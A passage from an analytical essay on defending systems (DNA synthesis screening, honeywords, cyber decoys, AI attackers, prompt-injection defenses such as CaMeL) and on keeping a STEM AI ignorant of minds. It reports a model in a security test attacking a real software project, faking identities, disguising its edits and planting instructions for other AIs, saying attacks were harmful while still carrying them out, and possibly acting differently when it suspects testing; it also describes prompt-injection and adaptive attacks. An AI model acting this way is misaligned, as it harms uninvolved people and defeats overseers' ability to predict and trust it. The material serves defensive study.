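The defenses discussed so far deal with a pathogen that someone has already released. Screening DNA orders is meant to prevent the release. Companies make DNA to order from a customer's sequence, and many laboratories now own benchtop machines that do the same. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health preparedness agency ASPR, describes the agency's guidance, which combines two checks. Software compares each order with *sequences of concern*, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The supplier also verifies that the recipient is legitimate, so screening requires knowledge of people as well as molecules.

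The sequence check is threat-specific because it depends on a list. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025 by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that existing screening software couldn't reliably recognize proteins of concern that the researchers had redesigned with openly available AI tools. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of variants at more than 75,000. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch before publishing, after which the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still work like the originals.

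Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the whole experiment took place on computers, so it doesn't establish how many of the variants would have been harmful. The 97% is also an average over designs, and a determined attacker would look for an exception. A more agnostic check would predict what a protein does from its sequence, whether or not the sequence resembles something on the list. One expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which future synthetic proteins will be of concern remains a significant challenge. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has built a proof of concept that watermarks AI-designed proteins, but a watermark can only identify designs from tools whose makers adopt it.

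Computer security researchers normally publish lists of attackers' options, as in Fett's attacker model, but in biology such a list can itself be dangerous. Esvelt proposes that scientists who discover a new hazard report it privately to the people who maintain the screening system. The maintainers would add it in encrypted form along with many harmless decoy sequences, so that even someone who learned which orders the system blocks couldn't tell which ones contained real hazards.

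US screening rules have recently become stricter. The guidance was voluntary when it began in 2010, and an executive order in mid-2025 left its future uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that these suppliers must send orders to a screener verified by NIST, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines will have to refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized. NIST will test the screeners by trying to get past them.

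The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover privately funded buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to fix this, and bills in both chambers would extend screening to every supplier. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers asked for such legislation in an open letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American law doesn't bind foreign suppliers, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that many would adopt its standards to keep selling to American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

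Until every supplier screens orders, the effectiveness of screening depends partly on what attackers know. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants to keep bad actors unsure which suppliers are lax, as Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random is caught 72% of the time, while one who knows which suppliers don't screen is never caught. A worst-case analysis would therefore assign no value to partial coverage. Most real attackers probably know less, so partial coverage has some value, but estimating how much requires a model of their behavior.

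Esvelt models adversaries in this part of his strategy and almost nowhere else. He sorts them by what they want into powerful nations, rogue states, extremists and zealots. The first three can be deterred at least somewhat, because they want to coerce or protect someone. Zealots want mass death, so he would have intelligence agencies watch for links between them and people with the skills they would need. An air filter in the waiting room works equally well whichever of the four releases the pathogen.

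A STEM AI could compare sequences and perhaps learn to predict what unfamiliar proteins do. It couldn't judge whether a new customer's explanation is honest, so a person would have to. Its biological knowledge could also help an attacker, which is why some developers remove some biology from their models' training data.

### Is it still worth preparing for particular agents?

Defenses that work against any pathogen can save money even if nobody ever attacks. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017. If cleaner air prevented a tenth of that, it would save $30 billion a year. Governments could then justify much of the spending without the probabilities that experts couldn't agree on in the dispute over the US bioterrorism risk assessment. In the Chinese-language report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins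 University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate.

Threat-specific measures are ready to use. The United States has enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, and doctors know it works. Antibiotics can treat people exposed to anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person and so would never show up as a growing signal in sewage. By comparison, far-UVC still lacks agreed exposure limits and good evidence from people, and Esvelt's ideal respirator didn't exist when he proposed it. *Testing wastewater for public health*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends running both kinds of sewage surveillance together, with untargeted sequencing to discover new pathogens and targeted methods to follow the important known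 ones. Combining agnostic and threat-specific tools also makes sense for the rest of biodefense, at least until the agnostic ones are proven.

Stockpiles need constant upkeep. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread internationally in 2022, a vaccine developed for smallpox defense proved useful against it. The US stockpile had once held about 20 million doses, but most had expired, and only about 2,400 were ready to use when the outbreak began.

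Planners also have to choose what to stockpile, and they can't always rely on records of natural disease. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, so an AI system that planned only for natural outbreaks would have little reason to keep the vaccine. The United States keeps it because a few laboratories still hold the virus, others might hold it secretly or be able to recreate it, and someone could release it deliberately.

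## What do defenders gain from exploiting how attackers think?

Deception works only if attackers believe something false, whereas air filters and passkeys work regardless of what attackers believe. Some researchers now design deception around known errors in human judgment, though much deception needs very little psychology.

### Planted credentials and honeywords

Suppose the hospital's IT staff leave a file on a server with the name and password of an administrator account that nobody uses. The file is a *decoy*, a fake meant to expose intruders. (People often call a decoy machine a honeypot.) Honest employees have no reason to try the account, so a login attempt almost certainly comes from an intruder. A decoy avoids nearly all the false alarms that make malicious open-source contributors hard to detect, and the staff need only assume that some intruders will try a password they find.

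But an intruder who knows that the file is fake will leave it alone, so a decoy is worthless against a worst-case attacker who knows everything about the network. Defenders can get a guarantee back by making fakes that nobody can tell from the real thing.

Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest used this idea in 2013 to detect the theft of password files. Services normally store passwords only in scrambled form, but thieves can recover many of them by scrambling guesses and comparing the results. Juels and Rivest proposed storing fake passwords, called *honeywords*, beside each real one:

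1. For each user, the login service stores 20 scrambled passwords in random order, 19 of them fake.
2. A separate computer stores only the position of the real one.
3. When someone logs in with any of the 20, the service asks that computer whether the position is right. If it isn't, the computer raises an alarm.

A thief who recovers all 20 and can't tell them apart has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The first login therefore has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, and the chance of getting into two accounts unnoticed is 1 in 400.

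To achieve this, the fakes must look like passwords that people choose. If 19 passwords are random strings and the twentieth is "Bella2014", the thief will know which to try. In 2018 Ding Wang and colleagues tested Juels and Rivest's methods for generating honeywords and found that an attacker could pick the real password on the first try about 30% of the time, so the first login would trigger the alarm only about 70% of the time. A thief who tries three accounts still has less than a 3% chance of avoiding the alarm, though a clever one would start with the accounts whose fakes look least convincing.

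Random passwords would remove this problem, and they also resist guessing. If the same generator produces the real and fake passwords, the 95% figure is exact for any thief who has only the file.

### The Tularosa study

Decoy machines apply the same idea to a whole network. If half of 100 machines were perfect fakes, an intruder who tried five at random would have about a 3% chance of avoiding every fake. Real decoys are imperfect and intruders don't choose at random, so the decoys' value also depends on what attackers expect to see and how they react when an attack fails.

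Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed the largest experiment on this question, the Tularosa study. The participants were professional red-teamers, penetration testers like those who attacked the HACMS vehicles. The analysis includes 123 of the 139 who took part. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Two of the four groups also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines would, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers told one group with decoys and one without that there might be deception on the network.

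| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported, on average | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The researchers had deliberately left some machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows. On both measures, the groups without decoys got significantly further than those with them. In the decoy groups, 52% of the commands with a target address were directed at a decoy. Thirteen participants without decoys copied valuable files from the network, compared with six who faced decoys, a difference just short of statistical significance.

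Decoys worked best as alarms. Every participant who faced them touched one before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The first alarm came after an average of 21 minutes in the group that hadn't been told about the deception and 12 minutes in the group that had, apparently because some people in the informed group went looking for it.

Participants reported more confusion when they faced decoys, and also when the researchers had told them about possible deception. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." One participant who was told about deception but faced no decoys complained of spending most of the day "going down rabbit holes". But the warning alone had no statistically significant effect on progress.

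The warning's effect beyond that of the decoys is less clear. Participants who knew about possible deception aimed one common attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 on average, against 1.7) and set off more alarms. But only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 in the other group, perhaps because they were more careful. They averaged 1.9 successful exploits, close to the other group's 2.3. Most of the lost progress therefore seems to have come from the fake machines, which the researchers could build because they knew how real machines respond to scans.

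Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left out most of the nonsignificant ones, so a few of the weaker results may be due to chance. The alarm finding doesn't have this problem, because it holds for every participant. *The Moonraker Study*, by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, also found that deception inside individual machines hindered participants in a data-theft task and increased their confusion.

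### Exploiting attackers' biases

In 2023 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced ReSCIND, a program to defend networks by exploiting attackers' psychological weaknesses. According to FCW's *IARPA's plan to hack the brains of hackers* (2023), it was to run for 45 months. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter, who led the Tularosa analysis, became its manager. Researchers in the program have concentrated on a few *cognitive biases*, or predictable errors of judgment:

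- **Loss aversion** is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.
- **Sunk-cost reasoning** is persisting with a failing plan because of the effort already spent.
- **Base-rate neglect** is judging by a striking detail while ignoring how common something is.

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, report on 61 skilled hackers who each spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated business network. For 41 of them, the researchers planted baits, each designed around a bias. For base-rate neglect, they created accounts with names ending in "-adm" that seemed to have administrator rights but didn't. For loss aversion, they left a notes file offering login details as a quick but risky alternative to a slower attack. Of the 17 participants counted as coming across that file, 12 interacted with it.

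In the main comparison, hackers who faced baits aimed about 50% of their commands at machines on the real attack path, compared with 68% for the 20 who didn't. The hackers who faced baits also set off more intrusion alerts on the one machine where the researchers compared the groups. Hackers without baits got further into the network, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. The fake administrator accounts did not significantly change how often participants used such accounts.

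These results show that baits can divert attackers, but not that they work by exploiting biases. A file that seems to contain a password would also interest an intruder with no biases. The researchers would have to compare these baits with equally plausible decoys designed without the theory of biases to measure what it added. The theory also gives inconsistent guidance. Beltz and colleagues designed the notes file on the assumption that loss aversion pushes attackers toward a risky shortcut, but their software for detecting loss aversion looks for attackers who avoid risk.

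Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues ran a tighter experiment in *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*. Each of 33 experienced hackers attacked two networks, both of which had a server that was up to date except for one very old program. An attacker who considered how rarely such a program appears on a well-maintained server should have been suspicious. In one network, this server also held about 20 fake files that resembled the hackers' target, and the hackers performed significantly worse on that network. But because both networks had the odd server, the comparison measures the effect of the fake files, which might have worked on any server that attackers searched.

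Other tests found some of the biases weak or absent. In *ReSCIND Phase 1 CTF Dataset*, Sherouse (2025) describes IARPA's own test, in which 26 participants showed limited susceptibility to one form of loss aversion. The results supported few of the program's main hypotheses, and the sample was too small to test others. In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) offered 17 students increasing rewards for three hacking tasks and told them they would lose everything they had won if they failed at any stage. None quit to protect their winnings. GrammaTech, which led a ReSCIND team, warns in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* that general psychological principles may not all apply in computer security.

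A defender might instead tailor deception to each attacker's personality. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed data from 33 of the GAMBiT participants and found that their scores on psychological questionnaires predicted which types of attack they used, while the baits had no significant effect on this. For example, participants who scored higher for reflective thinking moved from machine to machine more, relative to scanning. However, the data varied much more than the statistical model assumed, which usually makes results look more certain than they are. Defenders also can't give real attackers a questionnaire before an attack.

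### Would deception work on real attackers?

Red-teamers don't risk prison, and those in the Tularosa study had only a day, although more than half said their usual jobs last a week or longer. Criminals have more time to recognize decoys and more reason to avoid them. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues reply that they used the simplest kind of decoy, and that commercial ones, some of which let attackers seem to succeed, should be harder to spot. Honeypots on the open internet attract real criminals, but researchers can't control who attacks or what the attackers know.

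Attackers can also learn. Once a decoy product becomes popular, they can buy a copy and look for telltale signs. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* suggests that the effect of the Tularosa decoys lasted, but its data come from that same short exercise. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect some skilled groups to find ways around decoys, and point out that the decoys would still work against everyone else. (AI agents may react differently from people, as the next section discusses.)

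Decoys need upkeep too. If the hospital updates its real machines but not the fake ones, the fakes will stand out, much like the old program on Bhat and colleagues' server. Staff also have to answer the alarms and keep their own scanning tools from triggering them. The Tularosa study had no human defenders, so it doesn't show how much work this takes. A planted password takes almost no work to maintain, while a false network full of believable documents could need constant attention.

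Deception also seems to break a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The Tularosa results are a partial answer, because decoys still worked on people who suspected deception, although the researchers had told them only that it might be present. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues accept that decoys would probably work less well if attackers knew which decoy product the defenders used and where they had put it.

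The hospital could announce that it uses decoys but keep their locations secret, like a key, by placing them at random and moving them from time to time. This key is weaker than a cryptographic one because every failed attack gives the intruder a clue about which machines are fake. Honeywords fit Kerckhoffs's rule better, since thieves can know how the system works and still not know which of the 20 passwords is real.

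### A supplement to other defenses

Six Tularosa participants copied valuable files despite the decoys. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, and installing the patch would have stopped that attack on every machine, whatever the attackers believed. Decoys also do nothing against an intruder who uses a doctor's password to go straight to the patient records. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues call ordinary security practices essential but insufficient, and Ferguson-Walter says in IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* that layered defenses will always be necessary.

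Decoys are still worth adding because they can expose an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw. The alarm depends only on what the intruder touches afterwards. Setting up decoys for this purpose takes little psychology. A STEM AI could plant decoy passwords, generate honeywords for randomly chosen passwords and copy machines to use as decoys.

It couldn't run the kind of defense that Beltz and colleagues hope to build, in which a program simulates an attacker's biases and predicts how the attacker would respond to each trick. Such a program would need the skill at manipulating people that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The published experiments don't yet show that it would protect a network better than plausible decoys designed without modeling how the attacker thinks.

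## Does defending against AI attackers require knowledge of AI?

An AI system attacking a hospital's login service can send only the inputs a person could send, so a defense that holds for every input works against both. But many other defenses depend on how fast human attackers work, what their time costs and what fools them, and AI attackers differ in all three respects.

### How capable AI attackers are

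Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran largely through Claude. According to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently. The operators had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. They breached only a few targets, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work, so people had to check its results.

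By late 2026, models could do without that help in a harder setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. No model had beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April of that year.

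The models started with a computer connected to the network but no login details. Their only instruction was to obtain the scrambled password of the main administrator of the company's research systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the network's protections, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title was the time for a single run. The median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

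The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Security software ran on the network, but nobody was there to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not managed to attack fully hardened targets.

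Real attackers are using AI for simpler work. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap models with software designed for security testing, and the NCSC said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

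### An attack that nobody ordered

Some AI attacks have no human attacker behind them. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' anti-hacking filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

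In the worst case, while trying to solve its exercise, Mythos 5 targeted an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code, then created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The method resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin before the XZ Utils backdoor, but took days instead of years. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

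A threat model based on motives would have left out this attacker, because someone listing who might want to harm that project would have had no reason to include an AI taking a test elsewhere. One based on capabilities would have included it, because anyone on the internet can open several accounts and propose a change.

The incident also shows how hard it is to predict what an AI system will do by questioning it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the moment before the attack with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such edits, when they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample,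 even after 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples.

Five of the other six models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its behavior was being tested. A defender who asked these models what they would do and planned around their answers would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

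The software developer Simon Willison wasn't surprised that the agents attacked real systems, given that AISI had left internet access on and turned the filters off (Willison's weblog). AISI acknowledges that in some runs, errors in the instructions made the task look impossible to the agent within the rules. These conditions make the incident weak evidence about how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use. They matter less to the maintainer, who had no say in how AISI set up its test.

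### Defenses that assume human speed

Proofs and passkeys work as well against AI systems as against people, even if the AI is far more capable than today's. AI can still help an attacker find a false assumption that a proof relies on, but human attackers could also find one without AI.

Other defenses work only if attacks take long enough. When a vendor publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it repairs. Suppose a skilled person needs 14 days to turn that flaw into a working attack. If the hospital installs patches within 10 days, it is safe from that person. But if an AI agent needs only one day, the same schedule leaves the hospital exposed for up to nine days. Verizon's data suggest that many organizations take much longer than 10 days to install patches.

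KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to install patches within hours and connect less to the internet. Connecting less is the more reliable measure because it leaves attackers with fewer options, however fast they or the defenders work. Faster patching requires an estimate of how quickly attackers can work, and new AI models may soon make that estimate wrong.

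Rate limits can have the same weakness. Password-guessing programs have been fast for decades, so login services already limit the number of guesses. Few help desks limit phone calls in the same way, because a convincing call used to take a person's time and skill. Suppose each call has a 1% chance of persuading the hospital's help desk to reset a password. The chance that at least one call succeeds is about 5% with five calls, but more than 99% with 500 calls from an AI with a synthetic voice, if nobody notices the pattern. Requiring employees to show a badge in person would prevent these resets regardless of the number of calls.

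The low price of attacks also removes a protection for small organizations. A small clinic that no skilled criminal would have spent a week attacking could become worth attacking at $168 per attempt, or $168,000 for attempts on 1,000 networks, although attacks on real networks will cost more or less than those on AISI's simulation.

An alarm helps only if defenders can act before the intruder finishes. Suppose someone touches a decoy and the hospital's staff need an hour to disconnect the machine. That is fast enough if the intruder needs eight hours to reach the patient records, but not if an AI agent needs 20 minutes. Zero Energy suggests that strong protections can still delay an attacker, since even the better model needed a median of 15.4 hours with nobody trying to stop it. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding in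 52% of the evasion challenges compared with 51%.

The hospital could have software disconnect machines automatically, but a false alarm might then cut off a working ward. An attacker usually loses little when an AI agent makes a mistake. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The hospital has to decide in advance which machines software may disconnect without human approval, which takes knowledge of patients and wards rather than of AI.

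### Decoys and misleading text for AI agents

Some defenses work specifically against AI. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research put fake servers on the internet and added text designed to make a language model reveal itself. They also measured how quickly each visitor answered, because a person would usually take longer to read the text and reply. In three months they recorded more than eight million attack attempts but only eight possible AI agents. The count is out of date because it predates the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported, but defenders can use the same method to measure such a rise directly.

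Dario Pasquini, Evgenios Kornaropoulos and Giuseppe Ateniese went further in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). Their system, Mantis, runs decoy services that look easy to break into. When it detects an automated attack, it adds text to its replies that steers the attacker's language model. The text can keep the model busy with pointless work or lead it to expose the attacker's own computer. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of their experiments. Exposing that computer is legally risky because attackers often work through machines that belong to innocent people.

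Those experiments used models from 2024, and misleading text becomes less useful as models learn to resist it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on the security company Gray Swan's test of this resistance. Developers want the resistance to protect their customers' AI assistants, but an attacker who uses the same model gets it too. An attacker who knows about Mantis could also filter its replies before the model reads them.

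Ordinary decoys are more likely to last. In the summer of 2026, models from several developers reached real systems during security tests. Martin notes that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. A planted administrator password should therefore attract AI agents as well as people.

The psychological effects of decoys may not carry over to AI attackers. Many of the human hackers in the Tularosa study grew confused or wary when they suspected deception, but Mythos 5 sometimes took signs of fakery as a reason to proceed. In the follow-up experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, it often treated an ordinary file of instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an invented character and therefore a legitimate target, even though many real programmers use these tools. If other agents reason the same way, a network that looks staged might encourage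 them. Any defense based on these reactions should first be tested on current models, and the results could change with the next release.

### When the system under attack is an AI

Suppose the hospital gives its staff an AI assistant that can read email, look up patient records and send messages. An outsider sends a doctor an email containing instructions for the assistant to send a patient's records to another address. When the doctor asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant may follow those instructions. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions in material an AI system will read to get the system to follow them. Mythos 5 tried this during the July incident, leaving instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

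Programmers can prevent database injection by keeping commands separate from users' text. A language model has no such separation, because a user's request and an outsider's email both reach it as text. Developers can mark which text to trust, but the effect of the marks depends on how the model responds to them.

One response is to make the model better at ignoring such instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses. Some added warnings or reminders to the model's instructions, and others trained the model on examples of attacks. The developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses. They had mostly tested against fixed collections of old attacks or general search methods that took no account of the defense.

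Nasr and colleagues instead used attacks that adapt to each defense. A program proposes some text, measures how close it comes to working, changes the most promising versions, and repeats. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. These attacks broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. One defense marks the trusted text, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

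The paper applies the cryptographers' standard, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense anyone can break with a day's use of rented processors isn't secure in the sense that a cipher is, even if few criminals would run such a search against one hospital. They deliberately didn't measure how much effort each attack took, so their results don't show which defenses would still discourage an attacker with a small budget.

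Models have improved since then, as the Gray Swan result suggests, but an attack with a low success rate can still work if it is repeated. If each attempt works one time in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The hospital can't easily limit how many emails outsiders send.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

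The alternative is to assume that some text will fool the model and make sure that little harm can follow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle. CaMeL develops an idea Willison published in 2023, in which only one of two language models reads untrusted text.

Suppose a nurse asks the assistant to send Dr. Lind the document she requested in her last email. CaMeL handles the request like this:

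1. The *privileged model* reads only the nurse's request. It writes a short program that finds Dr. Lind's last email, extracts the name of the document from it, fetches that document and sends it to Dr. Lind's address in the staff directory.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the document's name, the interpreter gives the email to the *quarantined model*. This model can return a name but can't send messages, open files or do anything else.
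4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Anything the program computes from labeled values inherits their labels.
5. Before each action with outside effects, the interpreter checks the labels against the hospital's rules. One rule might be that a patient's document can go only to someone already allowed to read it. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the nurse.

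An ordinary assistant chooses its actions using both the nurse's request and the untrusted text, so a change in that text can produce any action the assistant can take. In CaMeL, the program depends only on the nurse's request. An attacker who controls the untrusted text can change the values the program works with, and perhaps which of its existing branches runs, but can't add a line that sends records elsewhere.

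A forged email could still make the quarantined model return the name of the wrong patient's file. The program would then try to send that file to Dr. Lind, and the rule in step 5 would block the transfer unless she was allowed to read the file. If she was, she would receive the wrong document, which would be a nuisance but would not leak anything to an outsider.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace messages. It completed 77% of them with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without the defense. The models also had to read and write nearly three times as much text, which makes CaMeL more expensive to run. Most of the tasks it lost required the assistant to read something before it could know what to do next. For example, a nurse who says "do whatever Dr. Lind's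 email asks" is letting the email decide what the assistant does, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

The guarantee doesn't cover side channels, like the delay that revealed the hospital's reset code. If a program contacts an outside website once for each positive test result, the site's owner can count the visits and learn how many there were, even though no message contains the number. CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of a summary, so a dishonest email can still produce a misleading one. Someone also has to write the rules, and if the system asks for approval too often, busy nurses will start approving everything.

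Newer work extends the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where planning ahead is harder because the agent has to look at each page before it clicks. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Hanna Foerster and colleagues had the trusted model write a complete plan with branches for what the screen might show. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of tasks. They also identified another kind of attack, in which a malicious page imitates the conditions for a branch in the plan. This sometimes lets the attacker choose which of the planned actions the agent takes, but not add new ones.

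CaMeL requires little knowledge of AI. Its designers needed to know that text can steer a language model, and then treated the quarantined model as if the attacker controlled it completely. Engineers treat captured computers the same way in systems that tolerate Byzantine faults. CaMeL's designers don't have to know which wording would fool the model, or why, so the guarantee doesn't weaken when someone finds better wording.

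### The difficulty for a system that may not model itself

A STEM AI could check CaMeL's interpreter or prove that labels always follow the data, but it couldn't serve as the privileged model, which has to understand what a nurse means. It could also plan for fast attackers if people supplied the figures, such as one day to exploit a new patch and $168 per attempt. Those figures describe capabilities, so the system could use them without knowing whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

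Work on decoy text and trained-in resistance, by contrast, depends on knowing how language models respond to what they read. A ban on modeling only human minds would allow that knowledge, but the stricter proposals also rule out models of AI systems. This makes sense here because what a STEM AI learned about another model's weaknesses could also be true of itself. A STEM AI would probably be a large neural network, trained with many of the same methods as the attackers. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that text designed to defeat the safety training of small, openly available models often worked on large commercial ones too.

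The same goes for studies like AISI's. To predict when Mythos 5 will attack, a system would have to learn how a model behaves differently during a task than in an interview, and how its behavior changes when it suspects a test. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about AI systems that know what their overseers will notice, and this is that kind of knowledge.

People could do this research themselves or give it to a separate AI system that they watch more closely. They might also have a STEM AI run an adaptive search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, which needs only a score for each attempt and no theory of why some text works. A fuzzer searches for crashes in much the same way. But the search would produce a collection of texts that mislead language models, and a capable system could learn about its own weaknesses from them, just as it could learn about people from a blocklist of their passwords.

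## Can a system able to do this work be kept ignorant of minds?

A capable STEM AI could learn about people from more than password lists, because much of the material that defenders work with was written by or for people.

### How knowledge of people gets in

Source code is an obvious way for the system to learn about minds. A programmer at the hospital might write a comment explaining that the login service waits 12 hours before logging people out because nurses complained about a shorter limit. Comments and function names don't affect what the program does, so engineers could delete every comment and replace every name with a random string.

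But the program's behavior would still reflect its users. The program hides a password while someone types it, allows a few wrong guesses, and asks for confirmation before deleting a record. A system could work out from thousands of such programs that their users make typing mistakes and sometimes have someone looking over their shoulder.

Vulnerability reports can reveal more about minds. A report on a stolen account may describe what a caller told the help desk and why an employee believed it. An editor could cut a report on a software flaw down to the technical details and lose little, but if the flaw is in the help desk's procedure, the caller's story is the main evidence.

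Specifications are the hardest to clean because they exist to serve human purposes. Suppose a rule lets any doctor open an unconscious patient's file, as long as a manager reviews the access the next day. The rule shows that people make exceptions in emergencies, and that they probably behave better when they expect a review.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do with the information. A fuzzer given private letters as sample inputs would only flip their bits. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic to whatever it receives. A language model can generalize from the text it is given, and it has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Claude, which wrote the proofs about 123 open-source libraries, is a language model.

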